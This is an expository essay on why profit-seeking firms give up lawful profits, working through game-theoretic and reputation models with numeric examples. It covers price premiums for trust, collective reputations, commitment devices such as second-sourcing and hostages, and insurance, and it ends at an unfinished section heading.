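# Why profit-seeking firms restrain themselves, and when it pays

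## What self-restraint is and why it needs explaining

From 1948 to 1996, American distillers kept their ads off television under a rule of their own trade association (Thomas Hemphill, *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*, Cato Institute, 1998). No law required it, although many broadcasters believed for years that some government agency had banned liquor advertising, according to *Will You Drink to That* (Broadcast Law Blog, 2007).

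Firms in many industries have turned down money they could lawfully have made, for example by leaving out a feature that would sell or charging less than buyers would pay. In the simplest economic account, a firm takes every lawful action that adds to its profit, so each of these cases needs an explanation. Economists have offered several, which differ on who benefits and how long the restraint should last.

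### What counts as self-restraint

Self-restraint means giving up a lawful action that would raise the firm's profit in the short run. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, gives the example of a timber company that could clear-cut its land. Clear-cutting is legal and profitable, but most people regard it as environmentally irresponsible. If the managers leave the trees standing, the company is restraining itself.

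If the law forbade clear-cutting, leaving the trees alone would just be obeying the law. That can cost a company as much as restraint does, but in American law, Elhauge explains, managers have a duty to keep the company within the law even when breaking it would be more profitable. They may turn down a lawful profit, but nothing obliges them to.

Cost-saving is not restraint either. A firm that uses less packaging because the packaging costs more than it brings in has given up nothing, even if it presents the change as environmental. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) remark in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that "win-win" cases, in which preventing pollution benefits consumers and also raises profit, were already becoming hard to find in the 1990s.

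Self-restraint also differs from charity because it changes how a firm does business. A company that makes a donation earns its profit as usual and then gives some of it away, so its customers and rivals see the same products, prices and advertisements as before. Occidental, an oil company, gave $50 million to build a museum without having to change how it sold oil, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the gift stand in 1991.

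The definition includes the words "in the short run" because people disagree about the long run. Managers who pass up a profit can nearly always say that goodwill will make up for it later, and outsiders can rarely prove them wrong. American judges mostly don't try. They defer to managers on how to run a company, under the business judgment rule, because, in Elhauge's account, courts cannot reliably work out what maximises profit. A definition that required a loss over the firm's whole life would be nearly unusable, and it would rule out most of the economists' explanations before anyone had tested them.

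The cost of restraint is the extra profit the firm would have earned in a period if it had not restrained itself.

Restraint is unilateral when one firm holds back whatever its rivals do, as the timber company does, and joint when rivals agree to hold back together, as the distillers did. Six large Wall Street securities firms also acted jointly in 1995, when they agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to head off legal restrictions. Joint restraint often protects a collective reputation, the standing of a whole industry, which each member's conduct affects. But a firm can free-ride, enjoying the benefit of other firms' restraint without practising it. Elhauge finds the same problem in a 1969 Delaware case about a corporate gift. The court approved the gift partly on the ground that such gifts make capitalism more acceptable to the public. But no single company's gift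 could do that, and a company that gave nothing would gain just as much from the public's goodwill.

It also matters what the firm limits. A limit on marketing doesn't change the product and saves the cost of the campaign, which is one reason rivals can sometimes gain by agreeing to it. A limit on product features changes what the customer buys and can also raise costs. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms choose to pollute less than the law allows, and cleaner production raises both the cost of each unit and the cost of the plant. A limit on price saves buyers money directly. Maxwell and colleagues mention earlier models in which a regulated firm lowers its price to keep the regulator from opening a review and cutting it further.

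### The advertising game

Suppose two firms sell similar products. Each decides whether to advertise this year without knowing the other's decision. The table gives their profits, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Second firm does not advertise | Second firm advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm does not advertise** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **First firm advertises** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

One way to read the numbers is that a campaign costs 4. If both firms advertise, the campaigns cancel out and each firm is 4 poorer. If only one advertises, it brings in an extra 6 at its rival's expense, pays 4 for the campaign, and ends up with 12.

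If the second firm does not advertise, the first earns 10 by holding back and 12 by advertising. If the second does advertise, the first earns 3 by holding back and 6 by advertising. The first firm should therefore advertise whatever it expects the second to do, which makes advertising what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The second firm faces the same payoffs, so both advertise and each earns 6, when each could have earned 10 if neither had advertised.

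This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the underlying game at the RAND Corporation and Albert Tucker formalised it, according to Econlib's *Prisoners’ Dilemma*. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Applications of Game Theory* applies it to Lowe's and Home Depot, two American home-improvement chains that each advertise even if both would earn more by stopping.

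Promising each other not to advertise does not solve the two firms' problem. Each can still raise its earnings from 10 to 12 by breaking the promise, and a firm that suspects the other will break it can avoid earning only 3 by advertising too. The firms would need some way to enforce the promise.

The game does not fit every market. Where advertising brings in new buyers instead of moving the same buyers from one firm to the other, both firms may earn more when both advertise, and then there is no dilemma. Even where the game fits, the firms may care about more than the profits in the table. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in a footnote to *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, that if the numbers represent only money, a perfectly rational player might still hold back out of concern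 for the other player's income.

### Four ideas that change the answer

The game above lasts one round, and everyone in it knows everything about everyone else. Firms mostly live in neither condition.

Start with time. A profit next year is worth less than the same profit today, because money in hand can earn interest. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit received next period. At interest rate r it equals 1/(1+r), so at 5% a promise of 100 next year is worth about 95 now. A profit two periods away is worth δ² per unit, one three periods away δ³, and so on. If a firm receives one unit every period for ever, starting next period, the whole stream is worth

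δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ) = 1/r.

At 5% that comes to 20, and at 20% to only 5. A patient firm and an impatient one can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the same restraint pays.

In repeated play, the same parties meet again and can respond to what happened last time. A firm that grabs an advantage today may lose profits later, when its rivals stop cooperating or its customers stop buying. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because the parties expect future dealings to be worth more to them than cheating once.

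A credible commitment is a promise that others should believe because, when the time comes, the firm will still find it best to keep it or will be unable to break it. Schelling saw that a party can gain by making its own options worse. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops shows the enemy that they will not retreat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that this tactic works only if the step is irreversible or very hard to undo. A promise that a firm can easily reverse will therefore gain it little.

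A firm's promises can be hard to trust because the firm often gets its reward before it has to make the sacrifice. Suppose a town builds a road to a factory on the understanding that the company will keep the factory open through a bad year. The company profits from the bargain as a whole, but once the road is built, staying open in the bad year only costs it money. A manager who looks only forward will then close the factory, so a town that foresees this won't build the road.

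The last of the four is hidden information. Buyers often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, and a firm may not know its competitor's costs. Buyers and competitors therefore try to infer what they don't know from a firm's conduct, so the firm has a reason to consider what they will infer.

### When restraint pays

Restraint pays when the present value of its benefits exceeds the forgone profit. The benefits may be extra income or an avoided loss, such as the cost of a law that never passes.

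Suppose a firm gives up 3 this year and as a result earns an extra 0.5 in every later year. At 5% interest the extra income is worth 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 today, so the restraint is profitable, but at 20% it is worth only 2.5 and the firm loses money. The break-even interest rate is a little under 17%.

Uncertainty can weaken the case for restraint as much as impatience can. If the interest rate stays at 5% but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the extra income stops for good, each later year's income counts for 0.9/1.05 as much as the previous year's. The extra income is then worth exactly 3 in total, so the firm only breaks even.

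Most restraint is harder to justify than a one-time sacrifice, because a firm that stays off television, for example, gives up the profit every year. If it forgoes 3 a year, starting now, and the benefits start next year, then at 5% interest the benefits must reach 3.15 a year for the policy to break even. An extra 0.5 a year would not be enough at any interest rate.

Outsiders seldom have the numbers to run this test on a real company. Elhauge suggests that the matter could be settled for the timber company if a rival known for clear-cutting offered to buy it for far more than its stock market value. The market value already reflects the profits that investors expect under the present policy, so such a high offer is good evidence that the trees are worth more cut than standing. If the managers still refused to cut after such a bid, I would not accept their claim about goodwill, because they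 would be refusing for some reason other than profit.

### Six explanations and four questions

Economists explain restraint in six main ways. Customers may pay a trusted firm a price premium, an amount above cost that the firm would lose by breaking their trust. A firm may gain by binding itself, for instance by putting up a hostage, something of value that it loses if it breaks its promise. Restraint may be a signal, an action that reveals a firm's hidden character because other kinds of firm would find it too costly. It may be pre-emption, meant to make a law, rule or boycott less likely or milder. It may soften competition, so that rivals earn more when they all hold back, as in the cell of the table where each firm gets 10. Or the owners may prefer restraint and accept the lower profit.

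Only owners' preferences can explain restraint that never earns back the profit a firm gives up. The other explanations all require the firm to recover that profit, and they differ on four questions.

One difference between the explanations for self-restraint is who pays for it. If customers reward trust, they willingly pay a premium. If restraint weakens competition, customers may pay through higher prices that they never agreed to. If the owners prefer restraint, the owners pay. Share prices offer some evidence. Researchers measure the effect of news on a firm by its abnormal return, which is the part of its share price movement that the market as a whole does not explain. When a firm announces a restraint that investors had not expected and think will lose money, its abnormal return should be negative.

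A firm's motive for restraint can also affect whether its conduct changes at all. A firm that wants to head off a law has to convince legislators that it has changed, and it may be able to do so without changing much. Maxwell and colleagues quote Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, who thought some of corporate America's environmental changes were genuine but "a good many" were superficial. Owners who restrain the firm out of conviction have much less reason to pretend to have changed.

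The explanations also differ on whether restraint lasts. Restraint meant to pre-empt regulation should fade when the threat of regulation does. A premium for trust should sustain restraint as long as customers would notice a breach and leave. An agreement among rivals is at risk whenever one member can earn more outside it, which is the case from the start in the advertising game.

Restraint that benefits a firm can help or harm the public. Two factories that agree to keep their waste out of a river and two shops that agree not to undercut each other are both practising joint restraint, and both pairs may profit. The factories' agreement gives people downstream a cleaner river, while the shops' agreement raises prices for their customers.

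## Restraint as a way to earn customers' trust

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many other workmen of equal or greater skill, which he attributed to the precious metals customers entrusted to them. A goldsmith on an ordinary wage could run off with the gold and earn the same wage elsewhere, but a well-paid one would be giving up a good living. Customers can likewise pay a firm enough that it would rather keep them than exploit them.

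Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace the idea back to Smith and work out how large a price premium a firm must earn for keeping its promises to be more profitable than cheating. Their model makes a strong case that restraint can be profitable, because it doesn't assume that firms have good intentions.

### Why customers have to pay more than cost

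Klein and Leffler assume that no court enforces a firm's promises and that its managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which leaves keeping customers' trust as the firm's only reason to behave well. The first assumption suits qualities that are hard to write into a contract, such as the taste of a hamburger, and also self-restraint, which no law requires.

Buyers cannot tell before they pay whether the firm will treat them well. They find out one period later, tell each other at no cost and never forget, so a firm that lets down one customer loses all of them for good. It cannot come back under a new name either. Customers could hardly punish a firm more harshly, but the threat of this punishment is not enough by itself to make the firm treat them well.

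Suppose a firm spends 10 a year storing one customer's photographs. It could legally sell what it learns about the customer to advertisers for 4, which would cut its net cost to 6, but customers dislike this. The cost of behaving well is c_h, here 10, and the cost of exploiting the customer is c_l, here 6. A manufacturer that can fit either a good motor or a cheap one faces the same choice.

If many firms compete and new ones can enter freely, the price of the private service falls to its cost, 10. At that price the firm earns nothing from a customer whose data it protects. If it sells the data, it makes 4 this year and then loses the customer, but it gives up no future profit, so it sells. Customers can work this out, so they will not believe any firm that promises privacy at 10. Nobody gets cheated, but people who would happily have paid 10 for a private service cannot buy one.

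A higher price changes the firm's decision. Let P be the price and r the interest rate, with all payments at the end of the year. A firm that protects the data earns P − c_h every year for ever, which is worth (P − c_h)/r today. A firm that sells it earns P − c_l once, which is worth (P − c_l)/(1 + r). Protecting the data is at least as profitable when

(P − c_h)/r ≥ (P − c_l)/(1 + r),

and this rearranges to

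P − c_h ≥ r(c_h − c_l).

*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) derives the price in this simple form for firms that each sell one unit per period. The left side is the price premium. On the right, c_h − c_l is the profit of 4 that the firm forgoes by not selling the data. Customers have to pay the firm interest on that 4 for as long as it doesn't sell.

At an interest rate of 10%, the premium is 0.40, so the price has to be 10.40. Protecting the data is then worth 0.40/0.10 = 4, and selling it is also worth 4.40/1.10 = 4. At a price of 10.20, protecting the data would be worth only 2 and selling it 3.82, so the firm would sell the data.

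A high enough price premium can almost always keep a firm honest. The premium also makes exploiting customers more tempting, but a firm that exploits them collects it only once, while an honest firm collects it every year. Klein and Leffler show that at 5% interest, a premium can work even if a dishonest firm could increase its output by up to 20 times before customers notice. Their main exception is money, which costs almost nothing to print.

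They compare the premium to "protection money". Oddly, it sets a minimum price. A firm that offered private storage at 10.10 would attract nobody, because customers would realise that the firm could earn more by selling their data.

The service without privacy costs 6, so privacy costs customers an extra 4.40 a year, and only those who value it more than that will buy it. Klein and Leffler expect people to pay most readily for protection where poor quality does the most harm. They point out that unbranded products had 7% of the American market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% of the market for children's aspirin. Those figures fit the theory, though shops may simply have stocked fewer unbranded products for children.

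### What slow detection costs

Klein and Leffler's customers learn the truth after one period. If they take n periods, the firm can exploit them n times before they leave, and the premium has to be at least

((1 + r)^n − 1)(c_h − c_l).

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, analyses the same delay. In the photograph example, at 10% interest, it has these effects:

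| Years until customers notice | Premium needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 10.84 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 12.44 |
| 10 | 6.37 | 16.37 |

The premium customers must pay for trust is about six times as large when mistreatment takes five years to come to light as when it takes one. With a ten-year delay, the premium exceeds the 4 a year that the firm gives up by protecting the data. Many customers who would pay 10.40 for privacy will not pay 16.37, and the firm will then have no reason to offer it. The reputation view therefore predicts restraint mostly where mistreatment is discovered quickly.

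Customers may also detect a breach of trust only by chance. Shapiro mentions safety features, which customers may not be able to judge even after buying the product. If customers have only a one-in-four chance each year of noticing that the firm sells their data, the premium has to be four times as large, or 1.60.

A firm has less to lose by cheating customers who rarely buy from it. A diner passing through a town may never return to the same restaurant, so the restaurant has little to lose by serving a bad meal. If the restaurant belongs to a chain, however, the diner can punish the chain by avoiding it in the next town. Klein and Leffler suggest this as one advantage of franchising. They make a similar point about firms that sell many products, which risk losing sales of all of them if customers feel cheated over one.

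Restraint also depends on the firm expecting future sales. If everyone knows which year the firm will close, it will exploit its customers in that year because it has no later sales to lose, so customers won't pay for good treatment then. The firm therefore has nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Trust can survive if customers know that the firm will close some day but not when. Even so, a one-in-ten chance of closing each year would raise the premium in the example from 0.40 to 0.89. A firm that expects to grow has more future sales at stake, so it needs a smaller premium.

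### Reputation as an asset built at a loss

The firm in these examples has its customers' trust from the start. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) models a firm that first has to earn that trust. Customers judge a firm by what it has sold before, so a new firm can charge only the price of the worst product on the market, however good its own is.

A new photograph service that protects its customers' data therefore spends 10 per customer in its first year and charges 6, losing 4. From then on it earns the premium of 0.40 a year, which is worth 4 at 10% interest, so it breaks even over its lifetime. If the premium were smaller, established firms would sell the data and leave the business, while a larger premium would attract new firms until it fell. Shapiro's model therefore sets the premium at r(c_h − c_l), whereas Klein and Leffler's condition sets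 only a minimum.

Slow detection makes the initial investment much larger. If customers need five years to find out how a firm behaves, an honest newcomer loses 4 a year for five years, a present value of about 15.2. It could in theory borrow that sum and repay it from the later premium of 2.44 a year, but lenders may be no better than customers at recognising an honest newcomer.

In this model, customers pay for restraint, but the firm's owners only get back what they invested. Shapiro warns that a trusted firm will seem unusually profitable if its accounts leave out the cost of building its reputation, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that it faces little competition.

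Klein and Leffler instead expect firms to compete the extra profit away by spending it on logos, signs and advertising, which would be worthless if customers left and so give firms a reason to stay honest. Rasmusen and Perri object that nothing in the original model forces firms to do this. If customers expect honesty only from established firms, newcomers cannot win them over at any price, and the established firms can keep the profit. I find the objection convincing, but it affects only who gains from the premium, not whether customers pay it.

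In Shapiro's model, a legal minimum also lowers the premium customers must pay to be able to trust a firm that goes further than the law requires. Suppose a new rule bans the most intrusive sales of data, so that a firm can make only 2 from a customer's data and its net cost is 8 instead of 6. This halves the temptation to sell the data, and the premium falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Customers who want full privacy benefit, but those who preferred the cheapest service can no longer buy it.

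### A small chance that the firm is honest

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can trust firms, but they can also expect every firm to exploit them. Rasmusen and Perri describe this second outcome. Customers won't pay for good treatment, so no firm gains by providing it, and the customers turn out to be right. A firm cannot escape by behaving well for a few years, because customers in the model have no reason to expect that past conduct will continue.

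Customers treat a good record as evidence because they aren't sure what kind of firm they are dealing with. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, studied this kind of doubt using the example of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. The store would lose money by fighting any one of them. If they all knew that it cared only about profit, they would expect it not to fight the last one, and by working backwards they could conclude that it would not fight any of them. But if they think there is a small chance that the store always fights, a store that cares only about profit can gain by fighting early competitors to pass for one that always does. It continues to do this until near the end of the series.

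*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) applies the idea to a firm and its customers. Each period, a new customer chooses between a custom product and a standard one, and the firm chooses how much effort to put in. In each pair of payoffs, the firm's is listed first.

| | Customer buys custom | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

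Low effort earns the firm 1 more than high effort, whatever the customer does. The customer should buy the custom product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. If they meet only once, the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, the customer would buy the custom product and the firm would get 2.

Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is honest, meaning that it always makes a high effort, and an ordinary firm imitates an honest one. A customer buys the standard product instead of the custom one only if they think the chance of high effort is no better than even. When the firm makes a high effort anyway, later customers should at least double the probability they give to its being honest. Starting from 1%, that probability can double only six times, to 64%, because a seventh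 doubling would take it past 100%. So at most six customers can buy the standard product.

*Reputation*, a set of lecture notes by Manea (2016), gives ln μ / ln π as the general limit on how many customers can refuse to trust the firm. Here μ is the probability customers initially assign to the firm being the honest kind, and π is the minimum probability of good conduct they need to trust it. If π is one half, no more than 19 customers can refuse, even when μ is one in a million.

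In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general result that as a firm's discount factor approaches 1, the least it can earn in any equilibrium approaches what it would earn if it could bind itself. For a patient firm, this rules out the outcome in which customers never trust it.

The firm has to be patient. At worst, the imitator in the example earns nothing for six periods and 2 in every period after that. At 10% interest, this is worth the same as a steady 1.13 per period, which is more than the 1 it would get without trust. At 20%, it is worth only 0.67 per period. The break-even rate is about 12%.

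The result also depends on customers not dealing with the firm for long. A large buyer that deals with the same firm for years may expect good conduct and still hesitate to trust the firm, because it fears how the firm will respond later. Mailath and Samuelson find that the guarantee is much weaker in such cases.

While an ordinary firm imitates an honest one, customers get the same treatment from both. They would notice the difference when the ordinary firm had little future business to protect.

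### Why such reputations fade

The customers in these examples can see exactly what earlier customers got. But customers often see only results, which depend partly on luck. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that in such cases a firm cannot permanently maintain a reputation for acting against its immediate interest.

Suppose customers were certain that the photograph service would protect their data this year. If some of them then saw suspiciously well-aimed advertisements, they would assume it was a coincidence. So the firm could sell the data without harming its reputation, and an ordinary firm would. Customers therefore cannot be certain, and an ordinary firm must sell the data at least some of the time. Its results will differ slightly from those of a firm that never does, and over enough years customers will learn which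 kind of firm they are dealing with.

An earlier draft, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), describes the firm's incentives. Once customers have a long record to go on, one more bad result hardly changes their opinion, so the firm loses almost nothing from a single lapse. It lapses repeatedly, and customers eventually find out. If customers could see exactly what the firm did, the first lapse would expose it, so a reputation could last.

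Customers may still partly trust a firm they know is ordinary. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table above, and the firm gets a good result 80% of the time when it makes a high effort and 20% of the time when it does not. Once customers know it is ordinary, it can earn at most about 1.67 per period, however patient it is, compared with nearly 2 at the start, when they were still unsure. In the simplest arrangement that earns it 1.67, it makes a high effort only half the time, and customers buy the custom product less often after a bad result. It could also end up earning 1 per period for ever.

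Mailath and Samuelson explain that Levine and Fudenberg's result still stands because it concerns a reputation's initial value. The reputation may fade so late that this value is hardly affected. A firm's founders can therefore profit from a reputation that later customers will find unfounded.

Some reputations last because customers keep becoming unsure what kind of firm they are dealing with. New owners or managers may run a firm differently, so customers have to judge it afresh. Customers can also trust a firm for longer when they know less about its past. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Qingmin Liu in which customers see only what the firm did in the previous period. The firm behaves well until they trust it, exploits them, and then starts again. In another model, by Mehmet Ekmekci, customers see only a rating agency's latest grade. They never learn enough to be sure that the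 firm is ordinary, so its reputation can last indefinitely.

Honest firms can also end up with more customers when people judge quality imperfectly. In Rogerson's model (*Reputation and Product Quality*, 1983), a high-quality firm loses fewer customers to disappointment and gains more new ones through word of mouth.

A firm can avoid some of the uncertainty by promising something customers can check. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, compares two ways of selling goods that are occasionally defective. Any defect may harm the reputation of a seller that promises good quality, even if the defect was nobody's fault, whereas a seller that promises refunds for defects will harm its reputation only by refusing to pay, which is easy to see. MacLeod concludes that relying on repeat purchases is not, in general, the most efficient way to enforce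 a promise. Where a contract can describe the conduct and a court can verify it cheaply, customers may not need to pay a premium for trust.

### When customers cannot tell firms apart

A firm can lose its customers' trust only if they know which firm mistreated them. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't identify the firm, its misconduct hurts the whole industry.

Suppose 20 photograph services look the same to customers. When all of them protect their customers' data, each earns the premium of 0.40. If one of them sells the data once, customers cannot tell which it was, so they permanently cut the premium they pay every service by a twentieth. The guilty firm gains 4 from the sale and loses 0.02 a year, which is worth 0.20 at 10% interest. The other 19 firms bear the rest of the loss. The premium would have to be 8, twenty times as large, to deter even a single sale. Each firm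 is free-riding on the restraint of the others, and has less to lose from selling data when the industry is larger.

Customers usually know something about the individual firm as well. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, studies groups whose members have their own records. Outsiders see these records only imperfectly, so they also rely on what they know about the group. In the working-paper version's model (Tirole, 1993), some members are always honest, some are always dishonest, and opportunists behave well only if it pays.

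Imagine an industry where 40% of firms are honest, 20% are dishonest and 40% are opportunists, and where half of the firms that have misbehaved still appear to have a clean record. If the opportunists behave well, a firm with a clean record has an 89% probability of treating its next customer well. If they behave badly, the probability is 57%. Suppose customers trust a firm only if this probability is at least 75%. When opportunists behave well, customers trust firms with clean records, which can give opportunists a reason to keep theirs clean. When opportunists behave badly, customers trust nobody, so opportunists gain nothing by behaving well. Two industries with the same mix of firms can therefore end up with opposite reputations.

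A single bad episode can permanently move a group from good conduct to bad. Tirole supposes that for one period the gain from cheating is so large that everyone cheats. Those who cheated now have spoiled records and less reason to behave well. Outsiders also suspect newcomers, because they cannot tell how long anyone has been in the group. If this suspicion will take long enough to clear, newcomers do better by cheating too, and the next arrivals are suspected in turn. A brief crackdown does not help, because cheating resumes before outsiders have regained their trust. Tirole presents this as an example and does not claim that every group would behave this way, but it suggests that an industry could still suffer from one scandal long after the firms responsible had gone.

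Tirole applies the same model inside a single firm. A car buyer does not know who assembled the car and can judge only the brand. Workers take care because the firm may dismiss those it catches doing poor work, and a job at a firm with a good reputation is worth keeping. If management becomes lax for a while, the firm's reputation suffers, its jobs are worth less, and workers have less reason to take care. If careless workers stay careless, the firm may have to replace its whole workforce to recover, including workers who did nothing wrong.

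An industry that wants to protect its collective reputation also needs to identify the members who damage it and punish or expel them. The chemical industry's shared code of conduct is the best-known attempt to set common standards. Without some penalty for breaking such a code, each member would still have the same incentives as the 20 photograph services.

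## Restraint as a limit on the firm's own later choices

A firm can arrange a penalty for breaking its promise, so that customers and suppliers can rely on the promise even if they know nothing about the firm's past. Losing the price premium is one such penalty, but customers have to pay that premium every year. Some other penalties cost nothing as long as the firm keeps its promise.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he came up with the idea of self-binding in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He later developed the idea in an essay on bargaining.

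Suppose a company would pay up to 140 for a warehouse, and the owner would sell it for anything above 100. Any price in between suits them both, and each knows that the other would rather give way than lose the deal. Before they meet, the buyer signs a contract with an outsider that makes it forfeit 50 if it pays more than 101. The buyer would now lose money at any higher price, so the owner does best to accept 101.

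The tactic works only if the owner knows about the contract and believes it will hold. It might not hold, because the outsider gets nothing if the buyer pays 101 and so might sell the buyer a release for 5. An owner who suspects this can hold out for 120. The tactic also fails if both sides use it. If the owner has signed a similar contract never to accept less than 139, there will be no sale.

### The seller that cannot promise not to discount

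A firm can have the same trouble with its own future prices. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, imagined one person owning all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would want to sell more at a lower one. Buyers who expected this would not pay the high price.

A hypothetical firm sells a machine that lasts for ever and costs nothing to make. A hundred buyers value it at 10 and another hundred at 4, and nobody wants more than one. The firm can change its price once a year, and everyone's discount factor is 0.9.

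If the firm can commit to never discounting, it charges 10, the first hundred buy at once, and it earns 1,000. Keeping that commitment is self-restraint, because next year the firm could collect another 400 by cutting the price to 4.

Without a binding promise, it will make that cut. A buyer who values the machine at 10 can wait a year and pay 4. She gains 6 by doing so, which is worth 5.4 today, so she buys now only if

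10 − P ≥ 0.9 × (10 − 4), which means P ≤ 4.6.

The firm earns 460 this year and 400 next year, and the 400 is worth 360 today. Its total revenue is therefore worth 820 today, which is 180 less than if it had been unable to cut its price.

The firm does even worse if it can change its price more often. With monthly changes, the wait for a discount is so short that the keenest buyers will pay only about 4.05. Total revenue falls to about 802, barely more than the 800 the firm would get by selling to everybody at 4 on the first day. Coase conjectured that a firm that could change its price at any moment would lose its monopoly power almost immediately.

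Kahn (1986) proved in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* that this extreme result requires the cost of making each unit to stay the same however fast the firm produces. If faster production costs more per unit, the firm expands more slowly and buyers wait longer for low prices. It still produces more at every moment than a firm that can commit itself.

Renting solves the problem without any promise. At this discount factor, a customer who would pay 10 to own the machine for ever would pay 1 at the start of each year to rent it. The firm can rent to the first hundred customers and collect 100 a year, which is worth 1,000 today. To rent to the others as well, it would have to lower everyone's rent to 0.40 and would collect only 80 a year, so it has no reason to. EconPort (2006), an online economics textbook, adds that such models led some economists to suspect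 monopolies of making products that wear out too soon, such as short-lived light bulbs.

The firm's promise leaves its customers worse off as a group. Without it, the first hundred buyers each come out 5.4 ahead, and the other hundred get a machine too. The promise lets the firm charge the first hundred everything the machine is worth to them, while the rest go without. The firm earns 180 more, and its customers lose 540 in total.

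### Inviting a competitor

Customers may instead fear that a firm will raise prices once they depend on its product. The firm can reassure them by helping a competitor enter the market, which is known as second-sourcing.

Suppose a manufacturer must redesign its product to use a new chip. Each year's supply of chips is then worth 50 to the manufacturer and costs the chipmaker 10 to make. The chip will sell for two years, and interest is small enough to ignore. By the second year the manufacturer has already paid for the redesign, so the chipmaker can charge the full 50, and the manufacturer expects it to.

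If the redesign costs 30, the chipmaker can compensate the manufacturer by charging only 20 in the first year. It collects 70 over the two years and spends 20 on production, which leaves a profit of 50, and it could not earn more by making any promise about later prices.

If the redesign costs 70, the chipmaker would have to pay the manufacturer 20 to take the first year's chips. That offer would attract people who would take the money and never use the chips. The chipmaker therefore sells nothing, even though the chips would be worth more to the manufacturer than the combined cost of redesign and production.

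Now suppose the chipmaker licenses a competitor to make the same chip from the second year. Competition brings the second-year price down to 10, so the manufacturer can pay 20 in the first year and still break even. By giving up all its second-year profit, the chipmaker makes a profit of 10 in the first year, when it would otherwise have made none.

In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) prove more generally that a monopolist can earn more by committing itself to later competition when customers' set-up costs are large, but can usually earn as much without that commitment when those costs are small. Licensing a competitor is also more convincing than promising low prices, because the chipmaker cannot easily get rid of a competitor that has already built a factory.

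### Putting up a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that firms secure business agreements much as rulers once secured treaties by handing over relatives as hostages. A supplier may be able to produce more cheaply with equipment that is useful to only one buyer, but it would be left with the equipment if the buyer cancelled. The supplier will be more willing to invest if the buyer puts up a hostage, meaning something the buyer would lose by cancelling.

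The photograph service could use a hostage to avoid charging a premium. It could make 4 by selling a customer's data, so it deposits 4 per customer with a trustee. The trustee returns the money with interest at the end of the year if the firm has kept its promise. At 10% interest, the firm would lose 4.40 by selling the data, so it doesn't sell. The price can then fall from 10.40 to 10, because the deposit costs the firm nothing if it keeps its promise.

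Someone still has to find out whether the firm sold the data. If customers received the deposit, they would have a reason to accuse an honest firm. Williamson recommended choosing a hostage that the giver values highly and the holder values very little. Sending the money to a distant charity would fit that advice better than giving it to the accusers.

### What a broken promise costs, and who can release the firm

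The usual ways of binding a firm to a promise differ widely in how much the firm loses if it breaks the promise and how easily it can get out of it.

| Device | What breaking the promise costs | Who can release the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with customers | Damages or refunds | Each customer, unless the terms let the firm change them |
| Feature built into the product | The cost of redesigning it | The firm, once it has rebuilt the product |
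| Outside audit | Exposure | The firm, if it can dismiss the auditor |
| Insurance | Dearer cover, lost cover or unpaid claims | The insurer, or a more lenient competitor |
| Charter and ownership rules | Lawsuits or the managers' jobs | The owners, or anyone whose consent they need |
| Published policy | Lost trust | The firm |

Contracts look strong, but a firm with millions of customers can often rewrite them by asking everyone to click "agree".

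A firm can design a product to remove an option that would tempt it later. The messaging service WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Its *Ads built with privacy in mind* assures users that the company therefore cannot use those messages to choose advertisements. Encryption is more convincing than a promise not to look, but it protects only what WhatsApp encrypts, and the company still uses other information, such as a user's country code.

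An audit can reveal a breach sooner, which reduces the premium that customers have to pay, though the audit itself doesn't punish the firm. The usual weakness is that the firm chooses and pays the auditor.

An insurer has its own money at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurers can monitor a firm, charge it according to its risk, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, and reject claims if it breaks the terms. But insurance also covers losses that would otherwise have made the firm careful. Critics of regulation by insurance have found that some insurers charged too little to win business and some encouraged clients to hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because a firm's customers give it less reason to prevent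 those.

A charter can outlast the managers who wrote it. Its protection is weaker if the owners alone can amend it, because anyone who buys the whole company can then amend it too.

### Two promises that were easy to undo

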